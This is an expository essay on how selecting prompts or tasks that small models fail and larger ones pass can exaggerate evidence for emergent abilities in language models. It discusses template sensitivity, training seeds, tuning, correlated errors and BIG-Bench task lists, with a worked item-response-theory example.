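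The share was higher in the smaller models. For Qwen, it was 65.6% at 0.6 billion parameters and 40.5% at 8 billion, though for Llama the difference was slight (56.8% at 1 billion and 53.4% at 8 billion). On Word in Context, it was 93% for the smallest Qwen model and 51% for the 8-billion one. Size may not fully explain this, because Sadrieh adjusted all the parameters of the two small models but used a lighter form of fine-tuning on the larger ones. Still, on a task like Word in Context, switching to a better template mostly changes which questions the small model fails. A study that selects individual prompts would therefore end up with a different set, even though the average may hardly change.

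Other measurements also suggest that small models are more sensitive to the template. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models with five templates that differed only in details such as letter case and separators. They broke down each model's confidence in the right answer into contributions from individual words and combinations of words, then measured how much those contributions changed between templates. Within a model series, the changes were smaller in larger models.

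The changes were also smaller in instruction-tuned models than in their base models, and adding one worked example to the prompt reduced them considerably. Comparing a small base model with a larger instruction-tuned one therefore can't show that size caused the difference in template sensitivity.

*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) also reports that outputs fluctuated more between prompts for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than for the 70-billion-parameter version. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the measure of fluctuation was 0.467 for the smaller model and 0.232 for the larger one. The gap was narrower on mathematics problems, at 0.366 and 0.284.

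Larger models are sometimes more sensitive to prompt format than smaller ones. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) deals with questions about images. Changing the format moved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL by 7.1 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.6 points at 32 billion. For Google's Gemma 3, it moved the larger model's accuracy by 5.9 points and the smaller model's by 3.9. Under some formats the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 32-billion one, so a search for prompts that separate the two could favour either model, depending on the format.

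Sensitivity to format may also depend on how close a model is to being able to do the task. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), three models calculated flows in a small electricity network. The weakest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was off by more than 20% in at least nine cases out of ten in every format. The strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained and lost the most from changes of format. Three models on one task aren't much evidence, but there is a plausible explanation. An awkward format can make a small model fail a prompt near the limit of its ability, but format hardly matters if the model has no chance of solving the prompt.

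A small model may also be able to work out the answer but fail to present it correctly. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) describes tests in which small models scored zero or close to it because they broke the required format. One model, told to pick one of three options, instead repeated part of the instruction in 276 of 500 cases. Others listed every option, which a lenient marking rule could count as correct. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), some outputs contained the word "ANSWER", a placeholder in the template that the model was meant to replace. These failures and wrong answers look the same in an accuracy score, so that study counts them separately.

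*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) shows how much knowledge a strict format can hide. The researchers damaged models and asked them questions in several formats, including one that required writing the answer twice. At moderate levels of damage, 83% of the errors in that format broke the template, and most of those outputs still contained the right answer. Models that got a question wrong in that format got it right 69% of the time when they had to give the answer only once. The reverse happened in 1–4% of cases. The percentages may differ for small models, which aren't the same as damaged large ones, but the same test would work on them.

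Two models that are equally good at a task can appear to differ when they must follow a strict format. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3% and 88.7% on hard mathematics problems when they could reason freely, but their scores diverged sharply under format constraints. A researcher looking for prompts that separate the two models under those constraints could find many, and might mistake them for problems that need greater mathematical ability.

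Researchers have to repeat each question in several wordings and formats to average out this kind of accident. It also helps to score whether the answer is right separately from whether the output follows the template.

### Templates developed on a larger model

Averaging over templates doesn't remove the bias if they all favour the same model. Researchers usually adjust a template until some model gives sensible answers with it, and if that is the larger model, the smaller one is tested with a template that suits the larger one.

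Suppose a small model and a mid-size model have the same average accuracy over ten templates, and each model's accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher picks the template on which the mid-size model scores highest and uses it for both models. The highest of ten values from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the mid-size model scores 7.7 points above its own average. If the template effects are uncorrelated between the models, the small model gets its average score, and the two appear 7.7 points apart although they are equally good. If the effects have a correlation of 0.5, the small model gets half of the benefit and the false gap is just under 4 points.

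Better prompt selection can outweigh an advantage in model size. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested how well nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, recalled facts, with about twelve wordings for each type of fact. Accuracy was 5 to 7 points higher when the wording was chosen using a large set of held-out questions than when it was chosen using five examples. Models with the better-chosen wordings often beat larger models whose wordings were chosen using only five examples.

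*PSD* (2026) reports that Memora, a system that builds up memories for AI agents, uses prompts tuned for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. With Qwen models, the same prompts often led to malformed output, missing fields and text that broke off early. The researchers rewrote the prompts for Qwen, with stricter format instructions and more suitable examples. This helped larger Qwen3 models, such as the one with 8 billion parameters, but those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion continued to fail. The original template was therefore partly responsible for the larger models' failures. Size is a more likely cause of the smallest models' failures, since rewriting the prompts didn't fix them, although another template might still have worked.

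Evidence on how well prompts transfer between models is mixed. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) optimised prompts for solving chess puzzles on one model and tested them on others. Performance improved in 31 of 49 model pairs, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in two. A prompt from a weaker model raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%. The paper also cites earlier work in which prompts from small models transferred well to larger ones, while prompts from larger models made smaller ones perform worse. If that is generally true, developing the template on the small model would be the safer choice for a study of model size.

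In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), giving a model a system prompt optimised for a different model lowered accuracy by only 1.4% on average across eleven models. However, about one answer in ten differed from the same model's answer with its original prompt. Some of those answers might also have changed in a rerun with the prompt unchanged. A small average effect can therefore hide changes on many individual questions, which matters when a study keeps or discards questions one by one.

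A fairer comparison would use either a template tuned separately for each model, with the same number of attempts, or several templates chosen at random from a list not tuned for either model.

### The training seed

A test that uses several templates and many answers still covers only one trained model. Another training run with the same model size, data and settings but a different seed might produce a model that passes the prompt.

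Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to see how much the random seed matters. In one task, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size, differing only in seed. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of models that handled the longer numbers well and one of models that mostly failed. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, they plotted accuracy against size separately for each seed. The curve jumped suddenly for some seeds and was nearly straight for others.

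The two clusters explain how performance can jump between two sizes without a sharp change in what models of those sizes can learn. As the addition models grew, the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. A researcher who trained only one model per size might get a failed run at one size and a successful run at the next, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

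Size did limit performance in some cases. In the counting task, none of the one-layer models, whatever their width, could count to lengths well beyond those in training, although all did nearly perfectly on the training lengths. Failure in every run is much stronger evidence that the architecture is the cause than a single failed run would be.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this with 80 different sets of random values. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two clusters. One scored close to zero because its models didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. The other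 scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around that level or above.

This kind of split can produce many worthless separating prompts. Suppose a researcher has one 0.5-billion-parameter model from the failing cluster and one 1.5-billion-parameter model that guesses at random. On 1,000 questions, the smaller model gets none right and the larger gets about 250, which gives about 250 separating prompts and no reverse ones. Subtracting the number of reverse prompts corrects for luck when luck affects both models equally, but here it would remove none of the 250. Neither model has shown any knowledge of the answers, and another 0.5-billion-parameter run might have guessed as well as the larger model.

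Zhao and colleagues also found the clusters in the models' loss, a continuous measure of how little probability a model gives to the correct text, so the clusters were not a side effect of marking answers as right or wrong. But the experiment replaced only the top of an already trained network, so it can't show how often complete training runs would split this way.

The random seed can also make a larger model fail. In a test of English grammar, models had to turn statements into questions. Most three-layer models scored around 70% and most six-layer models scored 100%, but some six-layer models scored zero because they had learned a simpler rule that gives the wrong answer on the test sentences. A comparison that used one of those runs would make the larger model look much worse than the smaller one.

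Baherwani and colleagues tested a number-repetition prompt on Pythia models of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with ten complete training runs at each size, each from a different seed. Some runs failed at the smaller sizes, but all ten passed at 160 million and at 410 million.

The runs that passed did so at different points in training, and larger models passed earlier on average. Whether a small model passes therefore also depends on when training stops. A model that fails at its final checkpoint might have learned the task with more training. If so, its failure reflects both its size and how long it was trained.

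Baherwani and colleagues also tested the 410-million-parameter runs on several examples of the repetition task and found that a single run learned them at different times. Seven of the ten runs solved every example, and they kept only those for a further analysis. The other three would have counted as passing on the first prompt and failing on another, although both prompts test the same ability.

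Ten seeds are far better than one but still leave a lot of uncertainty. If all ten runs at some size fail a prompt, up to 26% of runs at that size could still pass, using the same 95% limit as for repeated answers. Likewise, if all ten runs at 160 million parameters pass, up to 26% of such runs could still fail.

Seeds also matter in the later training of larger models. When Xu and colleagues ran one self-training method on Qwen3-8B with three seeds, accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. To average out this variation, researchers need separately trained models. They can use Van der Wal and colleagues' additional Pythia runs for models of up to 410 million parameters, but most larger models have only one public run.

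### How well the run was tuned

A small model can also fail a prompt because its hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, were poorly chosen. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Poor settings make a model perform worse than its size allows, and small models seem to have this problem more often. Training with extra seeds doesn't help if every run uses poor settings.

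Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with many randomly chosen configurations at each size and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million.

At these rates, giving every size the same modest amount of tuning can put smaller models at a disadvantage. Four random configurations have a 28% chance of including at least one good one at 4 million parameters, and a 73% chance at 134 million. Reaching a 95% chance would take 37 configurations at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. A developer who tried four at each size would often compare a poorly tuned small model with a well-tuned larger one.

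Lourie and colleagues saw the effect in scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls as models and training data grow. With four configurations per size, the expected relationship between size and loss was not visible. With 16 it was still unreliable, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. One reason is that there are fewer ways to get the settings wrong in larger models. Near the best configuration, the effective number of hyperparameters fell towards one as the models grew.

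Sensitivity to tuning fell clearly with size in models that apply normalisation (a rescaling of internal values) before each main step, but only slightly in models that apply it afterwards. The experiments stopped at 268 million parameters and mostly measured loss rather than success on particular prompts. Lourie and colleagues argue that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when they have the same loss, and they found this on several simple tasks. If so, a badly tuned small model would fail some prompts it could otherwise pass, but the results don't show how many.

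Tuning small models thoroughly takes fairly little compute. If training data grows in proportion to model size, one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million. A team that trains its own models can therefore try many configurations at the small sizes. Researchers who download published models can only report how the developer tuned each size, if the developer has disclosed it.

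### Failures that repeat

A small model can fail a prompt repeatedly for reasons other than its size. Under greedy decoding, it might pass a question in seven of ten reasonable templates and fail it in the other three. If a study uses one of those three, the model may fail even 1,000 times in a row. The upper limit of 0.003 on its solve rate after 1,000 independent failures would then apply only to that template and that trained model.

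A short calculation shows how to divide the effort. Suppose a researcher wants to know the solve rate on one question for models of a certain size, averaged over training seeds and reasonable wordings. The researcher uses r training runs and t wordings, and samples k answers for each combination. If the effects of seed and wording simply add up, the variance of the estimate is

σ²(seed) ÷ r + σ²(wording) ÷ t + σ²(answer) ÷ (r × t × k)

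where each σ² is the variance from that source. Taking more answers reduces only the last term.

Suppose the average solve rate is 0.5 and the variances are 0.09 for the seed, 0.04 for the wording and 0.12 for the answer. With one run, one wording and 128 answers, the standard error is about 0.36, so we learn very little from the estimate about models of that size. With four runs, four wordings and eight answers per combination of run and wording, the standard error falls to about 0.18 for the same total of 128 answers. Most of the improvement comes from adding runs, because the seed variance here is larger than the wording variance.

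The formula accounts only for errors that vary between repetitions. If all the templates suit the larger model, or all the small runs used a poor learning rate, the errors will be in the same direction, and more repetitions will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

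## What the selection does to conclusions about emergence

A study that offers separating prompts as evidence for emergence usually starts from two observations and draws four conclusions:

1. The small model scores close to zero on these prompts.
2. The mid-size model scores high on them.
3. The ability is therefore absent at the small model's size and below.
4. The ability appears sharply.
5. Its threshold lies between the two sizes.
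6. Abilities like this are common.

Wei and colleagues reached similar conclusions from whole tasks. They list the parameter count at which each ability appeared and mention "dozens of examples". A small model's low score on a whole task is a finding because the model could have done well, although the choice of which tasks to list can also introduce bias. Separating prompts, however, are kept only if the small model scores low and the mid-size model scores high, so those scores can't support the four conclusions by themselves.

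### Five models that improve smoothly

An invented example shows how far the conclusions can be from the truth. It uses five models that improve gradually, with no threshold anywhere. Their solve rates follow the logistic item curve, which comes from item response theory, a branch of psychology that analyses test questions:

solve rate = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Each model has an ability score, and a prompt's difficulty is the score at which a model solves it half the time, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains. A model solves the prompt 73% of the time if its score is one unit above the difficulty and 27% of the time if it is one unit below.

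Researchers use this curve, known as the Rasch model, for language models. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives the same formula, and *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) fits it to the answers of many models to estimate how hard each question is. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a related formula that also allows for guessing and replaces ability with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each step up in ability corresponds to multiplying the model's size by a fixed factor.

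Suppose the five models have abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the pool has 1,000 prompts, 200 at each of the same five difficulties. Each model answers every prompt once, and chance affects each answer independently. The researcher treats the model at −1 as the small model and the model at 0 as the mid-size model, and keeps the prompts that the first fails and the second passes.

| Difficulty | Small model's solve rate | Mid-size model's solve rate | Expected number kept, out of 200 |
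|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 73% | 88% | 47 |
| −1 | 50% | 73% | 73 |
| 0 | 27% | 50% | 73 |
| 1 | 12% | 27% | 47 |
| 2 | 5% | 12% | 23 |

The total before rounding is about 264. A model's expected score on new answers to these prompts is the average of its solve rates at the five difficulties, weighted by the numbers in the last column. For the small model, this is 37%. The next table shows the expected scores for all five models.

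| Ability | −2 | −1 (small) | 0 (mid-size) | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept prompts, original answers | 21% | 0% | 100% | 73% | 86% |
| Kept prompts, new answers | 21% | 37% | 56% | 73% | 86% |
| Whole pool | 19% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 81% |

A researcher who plots the first row will see an ability that seems to appear suddenly between the small and mid-size models. The second row shows a steady increase on the same prompts.

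### Is the ability absent in the small model?

The small model solves more than a third of the kept prompts when run again. The kept set includes 47 prompts that it solves nearly three times out of four. The plot of the original answers also contains evidence that the ability is not absent from the small model, because an even smaller model, at −2, scores 21%. The prompts were not selected using that model's answers, so selection did not lower its score.

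A score of zero on multiple-choice questions is also suspicious because guessing should do better. If a small model gets none of 200 four-option questions right, then probably either someone chose the questions because the model failed them, or the model didn't answer in the required format.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about unconscious perception. In a typical experiment, people see an image very briefly, respond to something else, and rate how visible the image was. Researchers then keep only the trials with the lowest visibility ratings and check whether the image still influenced the response. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, warned that regression to the mean can mislead researchers who select participants, trials or items after seeing the data.

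Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, argue that the field should abandon post hoc selection. They show that the lowest rating doesn't isolate trials on which people were unable to perceive the image. In their own data, people who gave that rating could often still tell the images apart. They recommend measuring how perception of the image and its influence each change over a range of conditions, because some of the resulting patterns are informative even if perception is never zero. The equivalent for language models would be to measure solve rates at several sizes and look at the whole curve.

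Even with this selection bias, the small model may really lack the ability. If it still scores near zero when researchers collect new answers, using several wordings of each prompt and models from several training runs, the selection can't be the reason for the low score.

### Does it appear sharply?

In the example, the plotted score rises by 100 points between the small and mid-size models. It rises by 19 points on new answers to the same prompts, and by 17 across the whole pool. The rise on new answers is slightly larger than the pool's because the rule tends to select prompts on which the two models differ more.

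A prompt can have a much steeper item curve than the ones in the example. Suppose we multiply the difference between ability and difficulty by ten before applying the formula. On a prompt with a difficulty of −0.5, the small model's solve rate is then 0.7% and the mid-size model's is 99.3%, which is a sharp change. The selecting models' plotted scores would still be 0% and 100%, as they are with the gentle curves, so the original answers can't be used to tell how sharp the change is.

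Critics of emergence often recommend replacing pass-or-fail scoring with a continuous measure, such as the probability that the model gives the right answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists this among the checks that strengthen a claim of emergence. The others are changing the prompt, examining slices of the data separately and looking for a mechanism.

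When prompts are chosen because small models fail them and larger ones pass, a continuous measure removes the part of the jump that came from luck in sampling answers, but not any part that came from the wording or a poor training run. Examining slices has a similar limit, because the chosen prompts are themselves a slice that the researcher picked based on results.

There is good evidence of sharp changes during training. Baherwani and colleagues followed individual prompts through the training of Pythia models and found that the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. The jump appeared in the probability itself, so it was not an effect of marking answers as right or wrong. But a sudden change during training is compatible with a gradual rise in the share of successful runs as model size increases.

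### Does the threshold lie between the two sizes?

The location of the jump depends on which two models the researcher uses to select prompts. If we select with the models at 0 and 1 instead, we again keep about 264 of the 1,000 prompts, and the plotted scores become 14, 27, 0, 100 and 79%. The apparent threshold moves up by one model, although the models and the pool are unchanged.

Each prompt in the example has something like a threshold, the ability at which its solve rate reaches 50%. For many of the kept prompts, this point is outside the interval between the two selecting models. About 47 of the 264 have a difficulty of −2, so even the small model is well above that point. Another 70 have a difficulty of 1 or 2, which puts the point above the mid-size model. These two groups make up 45% of the kept set.

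Even without selection, thresholds are hard to locate. Arithmetic, for example, has no single threshold within the GPT-3 family. Wei and colleagues list addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers as emerging at 13 billion parameters, and of four- or five-digit numbers at 175 billion.

Training data can matter as much as size. Zhao and colleagues retrained partly randomised 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and varied the share of MMLU questions in the training text. When the share was 5%, most of the 80 runs scored near zero because they didn't learn the multiple-choice format. When it was above 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing level or better. A researcher could therefore have found the size "threshold" for this format above or below half a billion parameters, depending on the training mixture.

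Baherwani and colleagues briefly trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial data, such as strings of matching brackets, before training them on ordinary text. In all four seeds tested, these models learned sooner than models without that first phase to repeat a word from earlier in the text. The benefit was inconsistent on another task, which required continuing a pattern, so the first phase isn't a general remedy. But the results mean a small model's failure may partly reflect how its training began.

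### Are such abilities common?

In the example, no prompt has a sharp threshold, but a researcher who finds 264 separating prompts in the pool of 1,000 may conclude that about a quarter of prompts show emergence. We would find about 171 separating prompts even if we compared the mid-size model with itself, by having it answer every prompt twice and treating its first answers as the small model's.

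The number of separating prompts also depends heavily on the difficulty of the pool. With the same two models, 1,000 prompts that all have a difficulty of −0.5 would yield about 387, while 1,000 with a difficulty of 2 would yield about 114. Emergence therefore looks much more common in a pool of medium difficulty than in a very hard one.

Under the logistic item curve, the ratio of separating to reverse prompts is more informative. If p and q are again the small and mid-size models' solve rates, this ratio is (1 − p)q ÷ p(1 − q), which equals exp(difference in ability) at every difficulty. The example pool has 264 separating prompts and about 97 reverse prompts, so its ratio is about 2.7, or exp(1). The other two pools would give the same ratio. Real prompts vary in how steep their curves are, so the ratio will be less stable in practice.

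### The selecting models stand out

In the plot of the original answers, the small model scores below a smaller model and the mid-size model scores above two larger ones, which is a warning sign of selection bias. If ability rises with size, the other models' scores should lie close to a rising curve, and only the two models used to choose the prompts should fall off it.

A poorly trained model can also fall below a smaller one, so this pattern doesn't prove selection bias. Sampling new answers helps tell the two explanations apart. In the example, the small model moves from 0% to 37% and the mid-size model from 100% to 56%, while the other three models stay where they were. A poorly trained model would still score below the smaller one. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* similarly advises reviewers to be suspicious of implausibly large effects, and notes that authors can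 run a simulation to show that noise and the selection rule didn't produce the result.

The warning sign can appear only if the study includes models that were not used to select the prompts. A plot of just the two models used for selection shows a rise from 0 to 100%, and readers have nothing to compare it with.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models answer questions truthfully, may be a real case of this bias. Its developers picked the questions adversarially against GPT-3. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 does no better than chance on it even at its largest size (175 billion parameters), while DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher scores more than 20% above chance. The selection could have lowered GPT-3's score. But Gopher is larger and comes from a different developer, and the smaller Gopher models also scored at chance although nobody selected the questions against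 them. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the contrast is due to selection.

### Related models that fail together

The warning sign gets weaker if bad luck tends to make models fail the same prompts. In the extreme case, luck depends only on the prompt, perhaps because some wordings help every model and others confuse every model. We can represent this by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for each prompt and passing every model whose solve rate is higher than that number.

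If the small model fails a prompt under this rule and the mid-size model passes it, every smaller model must also fail and every larger one must also pass. The five plotted scores are then 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100%. This looks like a perfect example of emergence, and neither model used for selection stands out from the others. The pool would contain about 167 separating prompts and no reverse ones, so counting reverse prompts would not reveal the selection bias either. Yet the models have the same smooth item curves as before. Rewording the prompts would amount to drawing a new random number for each one, and the models' scores would again be 21, 37, 56, 73 and 86%.

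Real models are somewhere in between. If half of the prompts in the pool share their luck in this way and the other half don't, the plotted scores are about 13, 0, 100, 84 and 91%. The models used to select the prompts still stand out, but much less, and readers of a small study could easily miss the difference.

Models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

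In that larger dataset, agreement was higher between models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size. In both datasets, it was also higher between more accurate models. Some wrong options are likely to be chosen by any model that can't answer the question, so choosing the same wrong option is not quite the same as failing the same questions by bad luck. Still, the result is a problem for studies of size, because shared errors are most likely to hide the warning sign when all the models come from one family.

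The way researchers run a benchmark can also make a model get groups of questions right or wrong together by chance. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no such groups when one model's answers were drawn independently, but they appeared when all questions in a pass over the benchmark used the same random seed or the same worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest pattern apart from overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Researchers who used that model as their small model would probably select too many questions whose correct answers have letters it avoids. When they re-measure, researchers therefore need to change the seed, the worked examples and the order of the options as well as collect new answers.

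### Differences inside the models

When researchers find an internal difference between a small and a large model on prompts that only the large one passes, the difference may not be due to size. Two training runs of the same size also differ in many internal details, and the same selection rule would find prompts that one passes and the other fails. Any detail that happens to accompany the small model's failures will therefore look like a general feature of small models.

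*From Approximation to Emergence* requires a claim that a mechanism has emerged to show that the large model's mechanism is qualitatively different from the small model's. The evidence should include interventions, such as disabling a component or copying activity from one model into another. Even then, the result holds only for the networks and prompts tested.

Baherwani and colleagues made a rare check of whether results from one prompt hold for another. In seven runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they compared the 16 attention heads that most influenced one copying example with the 16 that most influenced another. The two sets shared about 6 heads on average. They shared 10 in one run but only 2 in another, close to the one or two expected by chance. A list of important heads from a single prompt therefore describes the task fairly well in some runs but little beyond that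 prompt in others.

Their results also raise doubt about whether a well-known finding applies to other models of the same size. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, works out who receives something in a sentence. For example, when a text mentions John and Mary and then continues "John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Baherwani and colleagues note that training runs at about this size often lack this ability. The explanation may be entirely correct for GPT-2 small, but that model may be an unusually successful run for its size.

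A more convincing comparison would use several runs at each size, including some small runs that pass the prompt and some that fail it. If the small runs that pass have the same internal feature as the larger model, the feature is associated with success on the task, and size matters only because it makes success more likely.

### Evidence that separation can be real

Some prompts do separate small models from larger ones, as shown by studies that don't select prompts for this. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained five sizes of BERT, an older kind of language model that classifies text. At each size they trained ten models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 50 versions of each size for each task. One task was MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

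Comparing a single version of BERT-Large (about 340 million parameters) with a single version of BERT-Base (about 110 million) was inconclusive. On 7% of the questions, BERT-Large was right and BERT-Base was wrong, and on 4.5% the reverse was true. But two versions of BERT-Base that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different answers to 8% of the questions, although their accuracy was almost the same. The seed alone could therefore have made up to 4% of the questions look like prompts that separate the larger model from the smaller one.

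Averaging over all 50 versions gave much better evidence that size matters on particular questions. Between BERT-Mini (about 11 million parameters) and BERT-Large, the solve rate rose on at least 21% of the questions and fell on at least 6% (about 4% by a stricter calculation). However, the 21% includes questions with small improvements, so it isn't a count of abilities that went from absent to present.

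Zhong and colleagues also found that, among questions with similar accuracy in BERT-Medium, those on which accuracy had risen more from BERT-Mini to BERT-Medium tended to show a larger rise from BERT-Medium to BERT-Large. The correlations were weak, from 0.03 to 0.33, but they suggest that at least some real improvements are spread over several model sizes instead of happening in a single jump.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that different models learn skills in a similar order during training, with simple skills before the combinations built from them. They designed 91 tasks in advance, rather than choosing tasks that one model failed and another passed. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying text, forming plurals or naming a country's capital, and 38 chained operations together, such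 as translating a word and then reversing its letters.

One study tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each. A task counted as emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two orders of emergence averaged 0.81, with a low of 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Copying came first, simple changes to letters and words followed, and arithmetic with several steps came late. The agreement across families makes it unlikely that accidents in single training runs explain the order.

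The result depends on the definition of emergence. When emergence was defined as reaching 50% or 80% of a model's own best score on a task, the average correlation dropped to about 0.5, and for some pairs of models it was below 0.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can reach half of its own best score early without really being able to do the task. That is a reasonable defence of fixed thresholds, but fixed thresholds may also inflate the correlation. Tasks that a model never learned all tied for last place in its order, so two models that failed the same tasks would correlate more strongly for that reason alone.

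Some tasks also had only 5 or 10 questions, too few to show reliably when accuracy passed 80%. This matters less because the average correlation over 36 pairs was still 0.79 when accuracy had to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row.

As predicted, the combined task emerged no earlier than its components in most cases (54 of 76). It emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. Liu and colleagues also used tasks with similar internal representations to predict how accuracy on a held-out combined task would change during training. These predictions explained 68–84% of the variation on average, depending on the model, so the timing was at least partly predictable.

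The study supports the idea that some tasks are consistently harder to learn than others, and that a less trained model will fail some tasks that a better trained one passes. It offers less support for sharp thresholds, because the five smoothly improving models in the invented example would also reach any fixed accuracy on easy prompts before hard ones. Liu and colleagues timed emergence by the amount of training and left out Pythia models below 410 million parameters for poor performance, so the results don't show at what size a task becomes learnable.

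### Which conclusions survive

According to *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, selecting data is justified if, with no real effect, the result would be statistically independent of the selection criterion. By this test, whether choosing separating prompts is justified depends on the conclusion being drawn.

| Conclusion | Does it survive the selection? |
|---|---|
| The mid-size model does better on the pool as a whole | Yes, if the study scores the whole pool or reports both separating and reverse prompts |
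| The mid-size model does better on the kept prompts | Yes, if new answers show it, and only by the margin they show |
| A model that took no part in the selection gets a certain score on the kept prompts | Yes for those prompts, though shared errors can pull the score towards that of a related selecting model |
| A component helps one network pass a prompt | Yes, if an intervention shows it |
| Some tasks are harder to learn than others | Yes, if the order also holds in models that took no part in the selection |
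| The ability is absent at the small size | Only if failures continue across new answers, wordings and training runs |
| The ability appears sharply | Only if re-measured scores at several sizes show a jump |
| The threshold lies between the two sizes | Only if re-measured scores place it there, and then for that way of training |
| Such abilities are common | Only relative to a pool chosen without looking at the models' answers, and after subtracting what chance would produce |

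## How lists of emergent and of smoothly scaling tasks were drawn up

Much of the published case for emergence is based on whole tasks rather than single prompts. Researchers plot each task's score against model size and list the tasks on which the score stays flat and then climbs. These tasks are selected by their results, just as prompts are when researchers keep those that small models fail and larger ones pass. Luck on individual questions largely averages out over a task, but researchers still have to decide which curves count as jumps, usually after seeing them, and the list depends on which models, metrics and tasks they look at.

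### Sorting BIG-Bench by eye

The best-known list comes from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of tests for language models. Wei and colleagues classified all 210 of its tasks by how the scores of GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM models changed with size. They set no numerical limit for the "near-random" scores that had to come before the jump on an emergent task, because any rule would have involved subjective judgements. Two of them went through the tasks together and labelled as emergent only those on which they confidently agreed. Because they didn't work separately, we can't tell how often two independent judges would have disagreed.

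| Label | Tasks | Share of the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 58 | 28% |
| Emergent, first in GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
| Emergent, first in PaLM | 42 | 20% |
| Flat (no model beats chance) | 45 | 21% |
| Other | 40 | 19% |

The 67 emergent tasks make up 32% of the suite but 54% of the tasks that improved with scale. Either figure could serve as a measure of how common emergence is. Arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent relatively rarely, although some of the best-known early examples of emergence came from arithmetic.

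Wei and colleagues published the label of every task, so readers can check their decisions, some of which were borderline. They put the general arithmetic task under "other" because the ability appeared at 1 billion parameters, which fitted none of the categories. They also put TruthfulQA there, because the models beat chance on it but their scores didn't rise with size. Elsewhere in the paper, they give TruthfulQA as an example of emergence, based on results from the Gopher models. A task's label can therefore depend on which models were tested.

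The paper's lead author, Wei, later published a longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which names the model in which each of the 67 abilities first appeared. In 48 cases, it was the largest in its family: GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters (15 tasks), LaMDA with 137 billion (8) or PaLM with 540 billion (25). The evidence for a jump within that family therefore depends on one model's result. If training runs of the same size can succeed or fail depending on the seed, one more run might move the jump or remove it.

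The gaps between models are also wide. PaLM came in only three sizes: 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Wei's list also includes 44 MMLU subjects that emerged in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The next smaller Chinchilla model had 7 billion parameters and about one sixty-sixth of the training compute. A score could climb steadily over that range and still look like a jump on the plot, because no model lies in between.

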